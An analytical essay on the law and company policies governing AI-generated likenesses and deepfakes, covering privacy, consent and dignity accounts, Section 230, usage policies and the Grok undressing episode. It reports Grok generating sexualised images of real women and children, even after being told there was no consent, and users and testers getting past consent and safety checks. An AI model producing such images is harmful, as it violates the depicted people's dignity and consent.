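People can license their likenesses under the Code, but they cannot give up the right, transfer it or leave it to their heirs. If a licence has no clear end date, they can cancel it with reasonable notice. After a person dies, close relatives can object to misuse of the likeness, even though they inherit no right they could sell. Courts can order an apology. These rules fit a right that belongs to the person as such. The Code also presents it that way, placing likeness among the rights of personality and basing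 that wider group on personal liberty and human dignity.

Having two tests is useful when one of them doesn't settle a case. A model who licensed her photograph to a clothing company could presumably still object if the company defaced it to mock her. However, both tests require that the person be recognizable. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court considered an app that let users put other faces onto videos of performers in traditional dress. It found no violation of a performer's right to her likeness, because her face had been replaced, but held that the company had misused her personal information. Alia James, who objected to deepfakes on behalf of the performers whose bodies they use, would probably have to make the same kind of claim.

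### Privacy or property under Section 230

In the United States, how a court classifies a likeness claim can decide whether the victim may sue a platform. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, usually blocks a claim for invasion of privacy. But it does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", so a claim based on the right of publicity may go ahead if the court considers that right intellectual property. Two federal appeals courts disagree about whether such claims may go ahead.

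In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided payment and hosting services to websites. The publisher said those websites had stolen its pictures and violated its models' publicity rights, which the models had assigned to it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that "intellectual property" in Section 230 means only *federal* intellectual property. It reasoned that because state laws differ so much, including them would deprive websites of the protection Congress intended. Publicity rights come from state law, so Section 230 blocked that claim.

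The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, reached the opposite conclusion in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a New York convenience store had photographed the Philadelphia newsreader Karen Hepp without her knowledge, and the picture later appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating app. Hepp sued under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. The court held, two to one, that the exception also covers state intellectual property, and that this statute qualifies because it protects the commercial value of a person's identity. It did not decide whether other states' publicity laws would qualify.

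Suppose a Philadelphia newsreader finds a fabricated advertisement on a social network in which she praises weight-loss gummies. If she can sue in Pennsylvania under the same statute, Section 230 will not block her claim against the network. In California, Section 230 probably would block it. A claim for false light, a privacy tort, would probably fail against the network in either state.

Even in the Third Circuit, the colleague in the fabricated nude could have a weaker case against a website than a celebrity in a silly advertisement. Her likeness has no commercial value, so she may have no publicity claim under the Pennsylvania statute, and Section 230 blocks the privacy claims that better describe her injury. But Section 230 protects websites only from liability for material that someone else provides, so a company whose own software generated the picture may not be able to rely on it.

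Legislators who want people to be able to sue platforms thus have a reason to call a likeness "intellectual property", whatever they think is wrong with fabricating one. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, describes the NO FAKES right as a new federal intellectual property right, which should satisfy even the Ninth Circuit. Earlier versions of the bill included a clause to ensure this. In return, the bill would generally make platforms liable only if they knew that the depicted person had not authorised the replica. The DEFIANCE Act doesn't create a property right or make platforms liable, so the colleague could use it to sue the man who made the picture but not the website where he posted it.

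## Telling which account an AI company's usage policy rests on

A usage policy lists what customers promise not to do with a company's software. The company can rewrite it at will, without parliamentary debate. Companies rarely explain what they think is wrong with a fabricated picture, so readers have to infer it from the heading each rule appears under, what triggers the rule, what it exempts, and who can have a picture removed.

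As with laws, what triggers a rule deserves the most weight, which is why it mattered to the Oversight Board whether Meta's rule on sexual pictures said "derogatory" or "non-consensual". A heading is weaker evidence, since every rule has to be put under one. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations* quotes an older policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The policy's privacy section banned passing off AI output as human. Anthropic now puts a similar ban under disinformation, though it presumably objects for the same reasons.

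An exemption for satire reveals more about a company than about an American legislature because the company, unlike the legislature, is free to leave it out. Removal matters mainly on sites that host pictures. A company that generates pictures can refuse to make another, but it can't delete a file somebody has downloaded.

### OpenAI's likeness rule

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Under the heading "Respect privacy", it forbids using someone's likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice, "without their consent in ways that ...".

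Despite the heading, the rule doesn't require the picture to show anything private. It covers a realistic picture of a man reading in a library as well as one of him in the shower. The other items in the list include building facial recognition databases without consent, inferring employees' emotions, and predicting from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime. These all use information about a person, so "privacy" here means roughly what it means in data protection law.

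OpenAI's rule requires consent, but its words about authenticity limit that requirement to depictions that people might believe are real. The rule allows the picture of the colleague on the Moon, even though it uses her likeness without permission, because nobody at the office will believe she went there. A realistic picture of her in a library might fool people, so it needs her consent. The Danish draft similarly requires permission only for imitations that viewers might take for real.

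It isn't obvious what "authenticity" covers. Suppose an advertisement shows Kelly Clarkson praising weight-loss gummies, with "AI-generated" in the corner. Nobody thinks a camera filmed her, but many viewers will assume she licensed the clip. The label solves the problem if authenticity means only that a real event took place, but not if it also means that the person approved. The word "could" is also unclear, because a label can disappear, as it did when Elon Musk shared the parody of Kamala Harris. A strict moderator might reason that any realistic clip could eventually confuse somebody.

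OpenAI deals with sexual fakes elsewhere, under the heading "Protect people", where one line bans sexual violence and "non-consensual intimate content". This rule has no condition about authenticity, so labelling a fabricated nude as fake doesn't excuse it. Respondents in Kugler and Pace's survey made a similar distinction between pornography and other deepfakes. "Protect people" also covers harassment, the rule Helen Marsh would need against the pupils who showed her eating from a dog's bowl.

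"Empower people" separately protects viewers by banning deceit, impersonation and political campaigning. The senator who approved a fabricated clip of her own flood rescue would break this ban, even though her consent would satisfy the likeness rule.

### A stricter rule for uploaded pictures

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid using the company's image and video features to reproduce anyone's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights", whether or not the result could fool anybody. They therefore seem to rule out the Moon picture, which someone who read only the usage policies would think was allowed.

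This is close to a pure consent rule. "Express" rules out de Ruiter's looser test of whether the person would object. "All necessary rights" brings in property, because someone other than the depicted person may own those rights, such as a photographer or a company that bought a dead star's likeness.

However, the rule may be narrower than it looks, because the OpenAI terms define the features it covers by the models' ability to accept images and videos as input. The rule clearly applies to the pupil who uploads Marsh's portrait and asks for a cartoon, but much less clearly to the one who types a description of her grey bob and green coat. Benn and Kirkpatrick would both see some point in that distinction, since only the uploaded portrait has a causal link to Marsh's face or gives the software her biometric data. But OpenAI gives no such reason, and the wording may simply reflect which feature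 its lawyers were describing.

A customer can obey both rules by following the stricter one, but the difference between them makes it hard to say that OpenAI has a single view of what is wrong with using a person's likeness.

The company's rule for voices is clearer. Customers who create synthetic voices from text prompts may not reproduce a real person's voice without express consent, and they must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated. The consent requirement protects the person whose voice it is, and the disclosure requirement protects listeners.

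OpenAI has also treated famous people differently from everyone else. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) required explicit consent before anyone edited a picture of a real individual. But its image generator could depict public figures from a text prompt, and those who objected had to fill in a form. Putting that burden on the person depicted makes some sense if they are a prime minister, but very little if they are the football fan who became famous for crying.

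### Consent on the uploader's word

A company that requires consent has to find out whether the people depicted gave it. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that before uploading a photograph of other people to turn into a video, Sora 2 users had to attest that those people had consented and that the users had the right to upload it.

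The man who made the nude of his colleague could easily have ticked that box. An attestation is still useful, because it makes honest users stop and think, and it gives the company a simple reason to ban dishonest ones, who can't say they didn't know the rule. But it records only the user's claim that the woman in the photograph consented. She takes no part and may never learn that the claim was made. OpenAI evidently didn't think an attestation was enough, because it also applied stricter safeguards to these videos, and stricter ones still when a photograph included someone who looked young, and it watermarked every such video that users shared.

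Sora's "characters" came closer to real consent. People who made a character of themselves decided who could use it and could withdraw that access later. This fits consent as continuing authority better than a single ten-year licence does.

The service terms also contain a much weaker form of consent. Anyone who shares a picture publicly on OpenAI's services gives other users a limited right to remix it there. Benn would probably call this consent in name only, at least where the remix changes what kind of picture it is. A woman who shares a portrait of herself in a raincoat has agreed to let others remix it, but she probably did not expect a stranger to replace the raincoat with a clown costume.

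### Cruelty in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a heading about privacy and identity rights, but the rules under it concern information, such as health data and contact details. They don't mention fabricated pictures, though they would cover the hospital clerk who used a neighbour's file to make a video of the neighbour receiving chemotherapy.

Anthropic's policy instead lists non-consensual intimate imagery under a heading about cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct. It bans making such imagery, sharing it, threatening to share it and building tools to produce it, so a programmer may not ask Claude for help with a nudifying app. The next item forbids using the company's products to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" people, which is the most direct expression of the dignity account in any of these policies. The rule covers every version of the picture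 of Marsh at the dog's bowl made with software, because it applies whether or not the picture is realistic or made from an uploaded photograph.

The policy has no general rule that a likeness needs permission, so it allows the Moon picture. A separate rule on deception, under a different heading, prohibits users from impersonating real people to mislead an audience about where something came from, but it doesn't prohibit "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction".

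That exemption applies to the rule on impersonation, not the one on humiliation. A comedian whose video makes a prime minister look ridiculous could comply with the impersonation rule and still be unsure whether the video breaks the humiliation rule. On Waldron's idea of equal rank, mocking the prime minister for how she closed the hospitals doesn't humiliate her in the relevant sense, but the policy doesn't define humiliation. It is also unclear how the rule applies when a comedian asks for a humiliating clip of herself.

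Anthropic separately bans sexually explicit content, and the ban covers invented characters as well as real people, so it can't be there to protect the person depicted. An adult performer who licensed her face could not use Claude to write an explicit scene in which she appears, but this doesn't show that the policy puts dignity above consent.

### Privacy torts in xAI's policy

SpaceX now owns xAI, and the policy for Grok appears under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, forbids violating a person's "privacy or their right to publicity" and gives four examples: undressing real people or otherwise putting them in an intimate or sexual context, deceptively impersonating them, depicting them pornographically, and defaming them or portraying them in a false light.

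Apart from the references to nudifying and pornography, this rule reads like a summary of American tort law, and it names false light and the right of publicity. It appears under the instruction "Comply with the law", so it rests more on what someone might sue over than on a view about what is wrong with these pictures.

None of the four examples mentions consent. Read literally, the rule would stop the surgeon from generating a picture of his patient's reconstructed chest even if she had asked for it, because the picture alters a real person's image to show her in an intimate context. A rule that ignores permission usually rests on dignity. But SpaceXSI presents the examples as ways of violating someone's rights, and the picture wouldn't violate the rights of a patient who asked for it. Both readings are reasonable, so a surgeon who wanted to follow the rules would have to guess which one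 SpaceXSI intended.

The policy does little about degradation that isn't sexual. A cartoon of Marsh at the dog's bowl would mislead nobody, so it would be neither false light nor deceptive impersonation. She could point to the general ban on "abusive activity", or to the policy's request that users "be a good human", but a moderator would have trouble using either to decide a case.

### YouTube's removal requests

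YouTube hosts videos that people made with all these companies' tools, so its rules concern removal. In October 2025 it was extending a likeness-detection system to every creator in its Partner Program, which lets creators earn money from their videos. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*, a creator can ask YouTube to remove a video that "uses your likeness without your permission", and YouTube reviews the request under its privacy guidelines.

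Here too, the policy uses the word "privacy" for a consent test. The person depicted has to make the request, which fits both accounts, and a shocked viewer can't make it for them. Lack of permission lets that person complain, but the request is reviewed and may be refused. The detection system also favours people who already have an audience. If Marsh doesn't run a channel, she would have to find the video herself.

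### Three cases under five sets of rules

The table shows how the rules apply to the comedian's hospital video, a cartoon of a private person such as Marsh, and a video of a dead celebrity.

| Policy | Heading | Deciding phrase | Satirical video of a politician | Cartoon of a private person | Dead celebrity | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Respect privacy | "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Allowed if nobody could take it for real; silent on satire | Allowed unless it harasses or defames | Silent | Consent, but only where viewers might be deceived |
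| OpenAI, service terms | Image and video capabilities | "without express consent and all necessary rights" | Needs consent if the maker uploads her picture; silent on satire | Needs consent if the maker uploads a photograph | Silent, though an estate may hold "necessary rights" | Consent |
| Anthropic | Cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct | "Shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" | Allowed with clear disclosure, unless it counts as humiliation | Allowed unless it humiliates | Silent | Dignity, with deception under a separate rule |
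| SpaceXSI | Comply with the law | "Undressing or nudifying real persons" | Allowed unless sexual, deceptive or defamatory; silent on satire | Allowed unless sexual or defamatory | Silent | Privacy torts, with extra rules on sexual content |
| YouTube, as reported by Biometric Update | Privacy guidelines | "uses your likeness without your permission" | She can ask for removal; YouTube decides | The person can ask for removal; YouTube decides | The phrase covers only one's own likeness | Consent |

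The same comedian could get three different answers from OpenAI alone. The usage policies allow the hospital video because the word "parody" stays on the screen. The service terms forbid it if she uploaded a photograph of the prime minister to make it. Under the 2025 guidance, a still picture generated from a text prompt would have been acceptable until the prime minister filled in the form.

The failure to mention the dead matters most in OpenAI's case. In its statement about Martin Luther King Jr., the company promised that estates could block the use of a likeness in Sora, but neither of its current documents repeats that promise. Taken literally, a ban on using someone's likeness "without their consent" would rule out every realistic replica of a dead person, including a teacher's video of King explaining the bus boycott. The ban could equally apply only to people who are able to consent,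 which would leave Robin Williams unprotected. The company has to choose between these readings, and users cannot tell which one it chose.

### How Grok broke its own rules

A usage policy needs people or software to enforce it. In late December 2025, xAI released a feature that let Grok alter pictures and videos. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes how users of X soon discovered they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Some of the results showed women in violent and humiliating scenes.

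Several groups tried to count the pictures. AI Forensics, a research organisation, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent contained people in "minimal attire" and 81 percent of those people presented as women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 images of children. *Grok's sexualized deepfakes violate Canada's privacy law, watchdog rules* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner put the total at more than 1.8 million sexualised deepfakes in ten days.

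The totals probably differ because people disagree about which pictures count as sexualised, especially when they show someone in a bikini. A fabricated picture of a colleague in a bikini on a beach was a borderline case under the dignity account. It is much less borderline when a woman posts a photograph of herself fully dressed and a stranger publicly replies with an altered version that shows her in a bikini.

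Better wording would not have prevented this, because xAI's old policy already prohibited what Grok had been doing. A version of the *Acceptable Use Policy* from January 2025 forbade depicting people "in a pornographic manner", violating their privacy, and sexualising children. On 2 January 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted that Grok had published images of minors in apparent violation of the rule against sexualising children. The August policy specifically mentions nudifying and covers any "intimate or sexual context", which is broader than pornography.

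Staffing may explain more than the policy's wording does. According to internal documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate gave Grok 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X has published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, and none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

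### Which account the fixes followed

The company first limited the tool to paying subscribers, then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. Charging for the tool isn't based on any of the three accounts. It may make users easier to trace, but it doesn't change the complaint of the woman in the picture.

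On 14 January the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) adds that the change applied to all users on X, including subscribers. The restriction depends on what the picture shows, not on whether the person in it has given permission. Grok refuses a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit just as it refuses a man who wants to see his neighbour in one. It could still put the colleague on the Moon without her permission.

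A restriction of this kind fits the privacy and dignity accounts better than the consent account. It fits the dignity account only partly, because it doesn't cover depictions of a fully dressed person eating from a dog's bowl. The simplest explanation for the restriction is that software can recognise a bikini in a photograph but can't tell whether the woman wearing it consented.

IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports, as a further limit, that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. The limit therefore depends on the law where the user is. If two men in different countries each ask Grok to undress the same woman in a photograph, she has the same objection to both, but the filter might stop only one.

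Musk also distinguished real people from invented ones when he defended nudity of "imaginary adult humans", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. All three accounts support this distinction in principle, since an invented person has no privacy to lose, no permission to withhold and no rank to lower. But applying it requires a filter that can detect when a supposedly invented woman is real. The same article reports, from a June 2026 *WIRED* investigation, that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

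The clearest evidence about consent comes from findings that Grok still generated sexualised images of people when users told it those people had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports these findings, citing Reuters. No filter can verify consent, but Grok's apparently failed to act even when users said there was none.

Dupré quotes a November statement in which the company said that its protections are designed to refuse requests for "explicit images of minors or real people", and blamed users who had worked to get round them. "Explicit" is narrower than the "intimate or sexual context" in the August policy, so the policy could forbid a picture that the protections are not designed to stop. The policy also promises that the company will report suspected images of child abuse to an American clearing house, the National Center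 for Missing and Exploited Children, but the center has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90 percent of xAI's reports useless.

### What regulators have found

Of the main regulators investigating the episode, only Canada's has reached a conclusion. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) on 11 June. PIPEDA is the federal privacy law for private companies. According to INsauga's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked whether X and xAI had "valid consent" to use people's personal information to make deepfakes, and found that both had broken the law.

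OpenAI and YouTube use the same combination, placing a consent test under a privacy heading. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's statement announcing the investigation, Dufresne described the use of personal information without consent as a risk to people's "fundamental right to privacy". This reasoning doesn't depend on whether a fabricated body reveals anything, so it avoids Koplin and Bhatia's objection. It has the usual drawback of a data protection argument, since it also covers the Moon picture.

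Dufresne judged the later safeguards insufficient and recommended that X suspend Grok's functions until it had comprehensive ones. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that he also wanted X to show prominent warnings about AI before people post their information. Warnings are useful, but on the consent account they carry a risk. A company might argue that anyone who read one and then posted a holiday photograph had consented to deepfakes made from it, even though that person had not agreed to this.

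The companies dispute the findings, though xAI accepted some of the recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. Dufresne can't force them to comply. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has called for the power to fine companies and issue orders.

Britain's media regulator has that power but hasn't yet used it here. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) began on 12 January and could end in a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. In October, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom set aside the part about children seeing pornography to concentrate on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse. It had not issued even a provisional finding. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly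 assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the outcome as still open and asks whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools or only needed to enforce the rules it had.

In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, accusing it of misleading consumers about the safety of its products. Dupré reports that Virginia's attorney general said xAI had let Grok's creators "sideline consent to turn a profit". He was describing a wrong to the women in the pictures, although the legal claim concerns a wrong to customers. Anyone who inferred the state's view from the legal claim alone would miss the complaint that prompted it.

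### What a filter can check

A filter works from a prompt and perhaps a photograph. It can often detect nudity, a famous face or a photographic style, but the prompt and photograph usually don't contain the facts that matter most to the three accounts. A scar on a fabricated nude is a secret only because the maker's former partner kept it covered. Whether a comedian falling into a cake is in on the joke or is its target depends on who asked for the clip. If the colleague gave permission, it was in a conversation the filter has no access to.

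Companies that write very different policies may therefore end up with similar filters, which block nudity and well-known people and let most other things through. Such a filter can be stricter than the company's policy as well as weaker. It could block the prime minister's hospital video because it recognises her face, even if the video fully complied with the usage policies. A refusal is then poor evidence of what the company believes, just as the large number of Grok images was poor evidence of what xAI's policy allowed.

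Companies can do more to secure consent than use filters, if they are willing to make their products less convenient. A generator could refuse to depict any real person who hadn't enrolled. Sora was supposed to do this for living people, although Bryan Cranston's case shows that such a block can fail. X knew which account had posted each photograph already on its platform, and could have asked that account for permission before letting Grok change the picture. The person who posts a photograph isn't always the person in it, but a woman replying to strangers about her own holiday picture would have been asked.

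## Writing a likeness rule and testing it on hard cases

A company that requires a woman's consent before software changes her photograph still has to decide which pictures the requirement should cover. One way to decide is to write a rule for each account and test all three rules on the same cases. These drafts are for a company that runs an image generator, though a legislature could attach penalties to the same wording.

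- Privacy rule: Do not make or share a synthetic likeness that shows something the depicted person keeps private, whether the details are true or invented.
- Consent rule: Do not make or share a synthetic likeness of anyone who has not agreed to that use.
- Dignity rule: Do not make or share a synthetic likeness that presents or treats the depicted person as less than an equal.

The privacy rule follows Keren-Paz in covering invented details. If it covered only true details, as Koplin and Bhatia's argument suggests it should, it would exclude nearly every fabricated sexual depiction.

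### Eight cases

In every case except the last, the person depicted has not given permission.

| Case | Privacy rule | Consent rule | Dignity rule | Why the rules agree or differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual fake that its maker shows to nobody | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | They agree, though a dignity rule about rank alone might allow it, since he lowers her in nobody else's eyes |
| The same fake, shared with the label "AI-generated" | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | They agree, because none of them depends on viewers believing the picture |
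| A comic video of a prime minister auctioning hospital beds | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Her decisions are public business and open to mockery, but she never agreed to the video |
| A sexual cartoon of a named adult | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | They agree, because none of them requires realism |
| A dead activist made to swear | Allows | Forbids | Depends on the scene | Swearing isn't private and the dead can't agree to anything; whether it demeans the activist depends on the joke |
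| A flattering fake advertisement | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Praise neither exposes nor lowers anyone, but the advertiser needed permission |
| A respectful video that reveals a man's real, hidden illness | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Illness makes nobody inferior, so his complaint is about the secret and the lack of permission |
| A degrading clip that the person licensed | Allows | Allows | Forbids | She chose to show it, but the scene still presents her as inferior |

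All three drafts forbid sexual pictures, so that part of a rule is the easiest to write. Each draft gets at least one other case badly wrong. The privacy rule lets an advertiser use anyone's face, the consent rule lets a prime minister veto satire, and the dignity rule lets a hospital clerk announce a neighbour's cancer as long as the video is tasteful. The dignity rule's result for the licensed clip is also hard to defend if the performer knew what she was agreeing to.

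### What an image generator can observe

The private fake and the labelled one are identical when the software produces them, because the maker decides afterwards whether to share. A generator lacks evidence of secrets and consent, and it can seldom identify a private person or predict what the user will do next. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety report, acknowledges that some misuse is "more contextual" and that judging it takes additional information.

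The harms taxonomy by Bariach and colleagues helps to decide who should enforce which part of a rule. It sorts the harms of generated likenesses into seven groups:

1. damage to reputation
2. sexual harms
3. child sexual abuse imagery
4. threats to security, such as blackmail and fraud
5. misrepresentation of someone's culture or identity
6. misinformation
7. illocutionary harms, such as having to deny a fake

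The list covers harms rather than wrongs, so it can't settle which account is right. But Bariach and colleagues point out that only the people who build or run a generator can prevent harms that arise when it makes a picture, while social networks and users can prevent harms that arise when the picture spreads. If the work is divided this way, the people behind the generator have to stop the sexual fake. They can leave the video of the sick man to the site that hosts it, where he can explain that his illness was a secret.

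Bariach and colleagues also separate harms that anyone can see in a picture from harms that depend on context. A nude picture can harm the woman in it whatever the viewer knows about her, while a fabricated picture of Donald Trump's arrest means little to someone who has never heard of his trial. Software detects nudity much better than it detects what a picture implies about someone.

Whether the company can tell who is in a picture depends on how the likeness got there. Some models have learned famous faces from their training data, so a name in the prompt is enough, and the company can read the name. Bariach and colleagues call this capacity "indexical sufficiency". With openly available models, users can add a small file trained on pictures of one person, and the original developer may never see that file. With a nudifying app, the user uploads a photograph of a woman, so the model works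 even if it never learned her face, and the company receives her picture without her name.

A rule also needs a definition of a likeness. Bariach and colleagues define it as a depiction that sufficiently identifies a person and is likely to leave viewers uncertain whether it represents them. The uncertainty requirement comes from court cases about celebrity look-alikes. It fits badly with a cartoon that has Helen Marsh's name underneath, since nobody at her school doubts that it represents her. A rule for generators should therefore keep only the identification requirement.

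### Attestation and verified opt-in

Because companies can't observe consent directly, they rely on proxies, which are checkable signs that usually accompany it. The simplest is attestation, in which the user ticks a box to say that the person agreed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies took no basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. According to Dataconomy (2025), four asked only for a tick, and testers got past a fifth company's requirement for a live recording. The remaining company, Descript, made customers record a set statement of consent, which is harder to fake. More than a year later, Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked regulators to investigate Speechify, one of the four, alleging that it still relied on little more than a checkbox.

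Verified opt-in is stronger because the depicted person takes part. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* explains that adult account owners can record their own face and voice, then put themselves into generated videos. The person asking for the video is therefore normally the person in it. The owner can later delete the avatar, which prevents new videos but doesn't remove those already published. This works well for someone who wants a video of herself fighting a dragon, but it doesn't help a man who wants to put his wife in a birthday video. It also excludes people who have died, since they can't enrol.

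Enrolment also reduces people's privacy. To find fakes of enrolled creators, YouTube asks them for government identification and a video of their face, and may keep the face data for up to three years after they last sign in. Its software must also scan the faces of everybody else in newly uploaded videos, including children, though it discards those scans immediately. In 2026 YouTube opened the system to all creators over 18, as Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes* reported.

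Simple opt-in also treats consent as all or nothing. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry where people record which uses they allow. Software would check the registry before generating anything. In the paper's example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes allows people to use the voice for their own songs but not for other people's, so the software refuses.

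Anyone missing from the registry is treated as having refused consent. This protects a bus driver who has never heard of the registry, but it also stops his daughter from depicting him on the Moon. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who would run such a registry or how it would work across legal systems, that users might try to game it, and that famous artists might gain the most from it.

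Even with a perfect registry, the software would still have to apply its records correctly. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, gave five AI systems a portrait of Ren, a request from a fictional marketing team, and a record of what Ren had permitted. When the prompt stated that a use needed valid permission, the systems approved no forbidden uses in the main experiment's 540 attempts. Without that instruction, they wrote the requested advertising material in 12 of 75 attempts.

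In a second experiment, when there was no permission on record, adding a note about the picture's origin raised wrongful approvals from 0 of 29 attempts to 5 of 30. All five involved a portrait that the note correctly described as AI-generated, and the systems' stated reason was that such a picture didn't show a real person. Ren tested only one person and one generated portrait, so the result doesn't show how common the mistake is. But a drafter can guard against it by stating in the rule that it covers AI-generated pictures of real people.

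### Lists of names and content filters

A list of names blocks requests that mention anyone on it. It is easy to run, but it protects only the people someone thought to include, so it would cover the prime minister and leave out Marsh. It also blocks the hospital satire along with the sexual fake, because both prompts contain the same name. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models with requests for celebrities, fictional characters and logos. Most of the models refused requests that named the subject far more often than requests that only described it.

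OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes content filters that check the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished image. Checking the finished image matters because an innocent prompt can produce a sexualised picture. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to break its rules, a forbidden image from the main model reached the user 1.09 percent of the time overall and 0.52 percent of the time for sexual prompts. The rate was 1.64 percent in a mixed category that included compromising pictures of real people. Because the prompts were deliberately difficult, these rates don't show how often ordinary users get such pictures.

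However accurate it is, a content filter still can't check for permission or secrets.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator receives 10,000 requests for pictures of real people. In 300, the picture would be degrading and the person hasn't agreed to it. In 9,000, it would be harmless but nobody has asked the person, as with the colleague on the Moon. In the other 700, it would be harmless and the person has agreed. These numbers and the error rates that follow are assumptions.

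A content filter catches 95 percent of the degrading pictures and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the harmless ones. It stops 285 of the 300 degrading pictures, misses the other 15, and blocks 194 of the 9,700 harmless ones.

Under an attestation rule, users must instead state that the person depicted agreed. If users lie in 80 percent of the 300 degrading requests, the rule lets 240 of those pictures through. If users answer honestly in all 9,000 harmless requests, the rule blocks all of them.

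| Method | Degrading pictures let through | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 15 | 194 |
| Attestation | 240 | 9,000 |
| Both together | 12 | 9,014 |

The last row assumes that the filter catches liars' pictures as often as anyone else's. Under that assumption, adding attestation to the filter stops three more degrading pictures and blocks 8,820 more harmless ones. In practice, many people making a birthday card would tick the box without asking anyone, so the rule would block fewer harmless pictures and collect thousands of false statements.

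The comparison depends on calling the 9,000 pictures harmless. On the strict consent account, each of them wrongs the person shown. By that count, the filter lets through 8,835 wrongful pictures and the attestation rule only 240. We can't settle that disagreement by counting pictures, but a company's choice of method depends heavily on it.

The assumed error rates are fairly realistic for sexual pictures. In its tests of Sora 2, OpenAI blocked 98.4 percent of unsafe sexual content that used a likeness and let through 97.6 percent of acceptable content. At those rates, the filter would block about 295 of the 300 degrading pictures and about 233 harmless ones. Other kinds of degradation are probably harder to detect. Suppose 100 of the 300 resembled the picture of Marsh at the dog's bowl, and the filter caught only half of those but caught the others at the rate first assumed. It would then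 miss 60 degrading pictures instead of 15, which is still far fewer than attestation lets through.

### A combined rule

Each account handles some cases better than others, so a sensible rule can use all three if it states which account applies to which depictions. The following draft covers any image, video or voice that identifies a real person to people who know them, whether or not it is realistic or AI-generated.

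1. Sexual and nude pictures (consent): Do not make or share one unless the person shown is an adult who has agreed to that particular picture, and the company has confirmed this with them. Never make or share one of a child.
2. Private facts (privacy): Do not use a likeness to reveal a true fact that the person keeps private, unless the public has a legitimate interest in it.
3. Degrading scenes (dignity): Do not show someone as an animal, as property or as begging for a master's attention, unless they knowingly agreed. Mockery of what public figures do in their public roles is exempt.
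4. Advertisements and realistic speech (consent): Without someone's agreement, do not make them endorse anything or say something that viewers could mistake for their own words. Clearly marked satire is exempt.
5. The dead (dignity, with consent for a limited time): The ban on degrading scenes protects everyone permanently. The rule on advertisements and speech applies for twenty years after death, and the company follows any wishes the person left.
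6. Everything else: No permission needed.

This draft still forbids all three sexual pictures in the table. It allows the comic video but not the fake advertisement or the video of the sick man, and it lets the performer license the humiliating clip of herself. A user could depict an activist who died in 1968 swearing at a parking ticket, but not thanking a slave owner. A user could also depict the colleague on the Moon without asking the colleague first.

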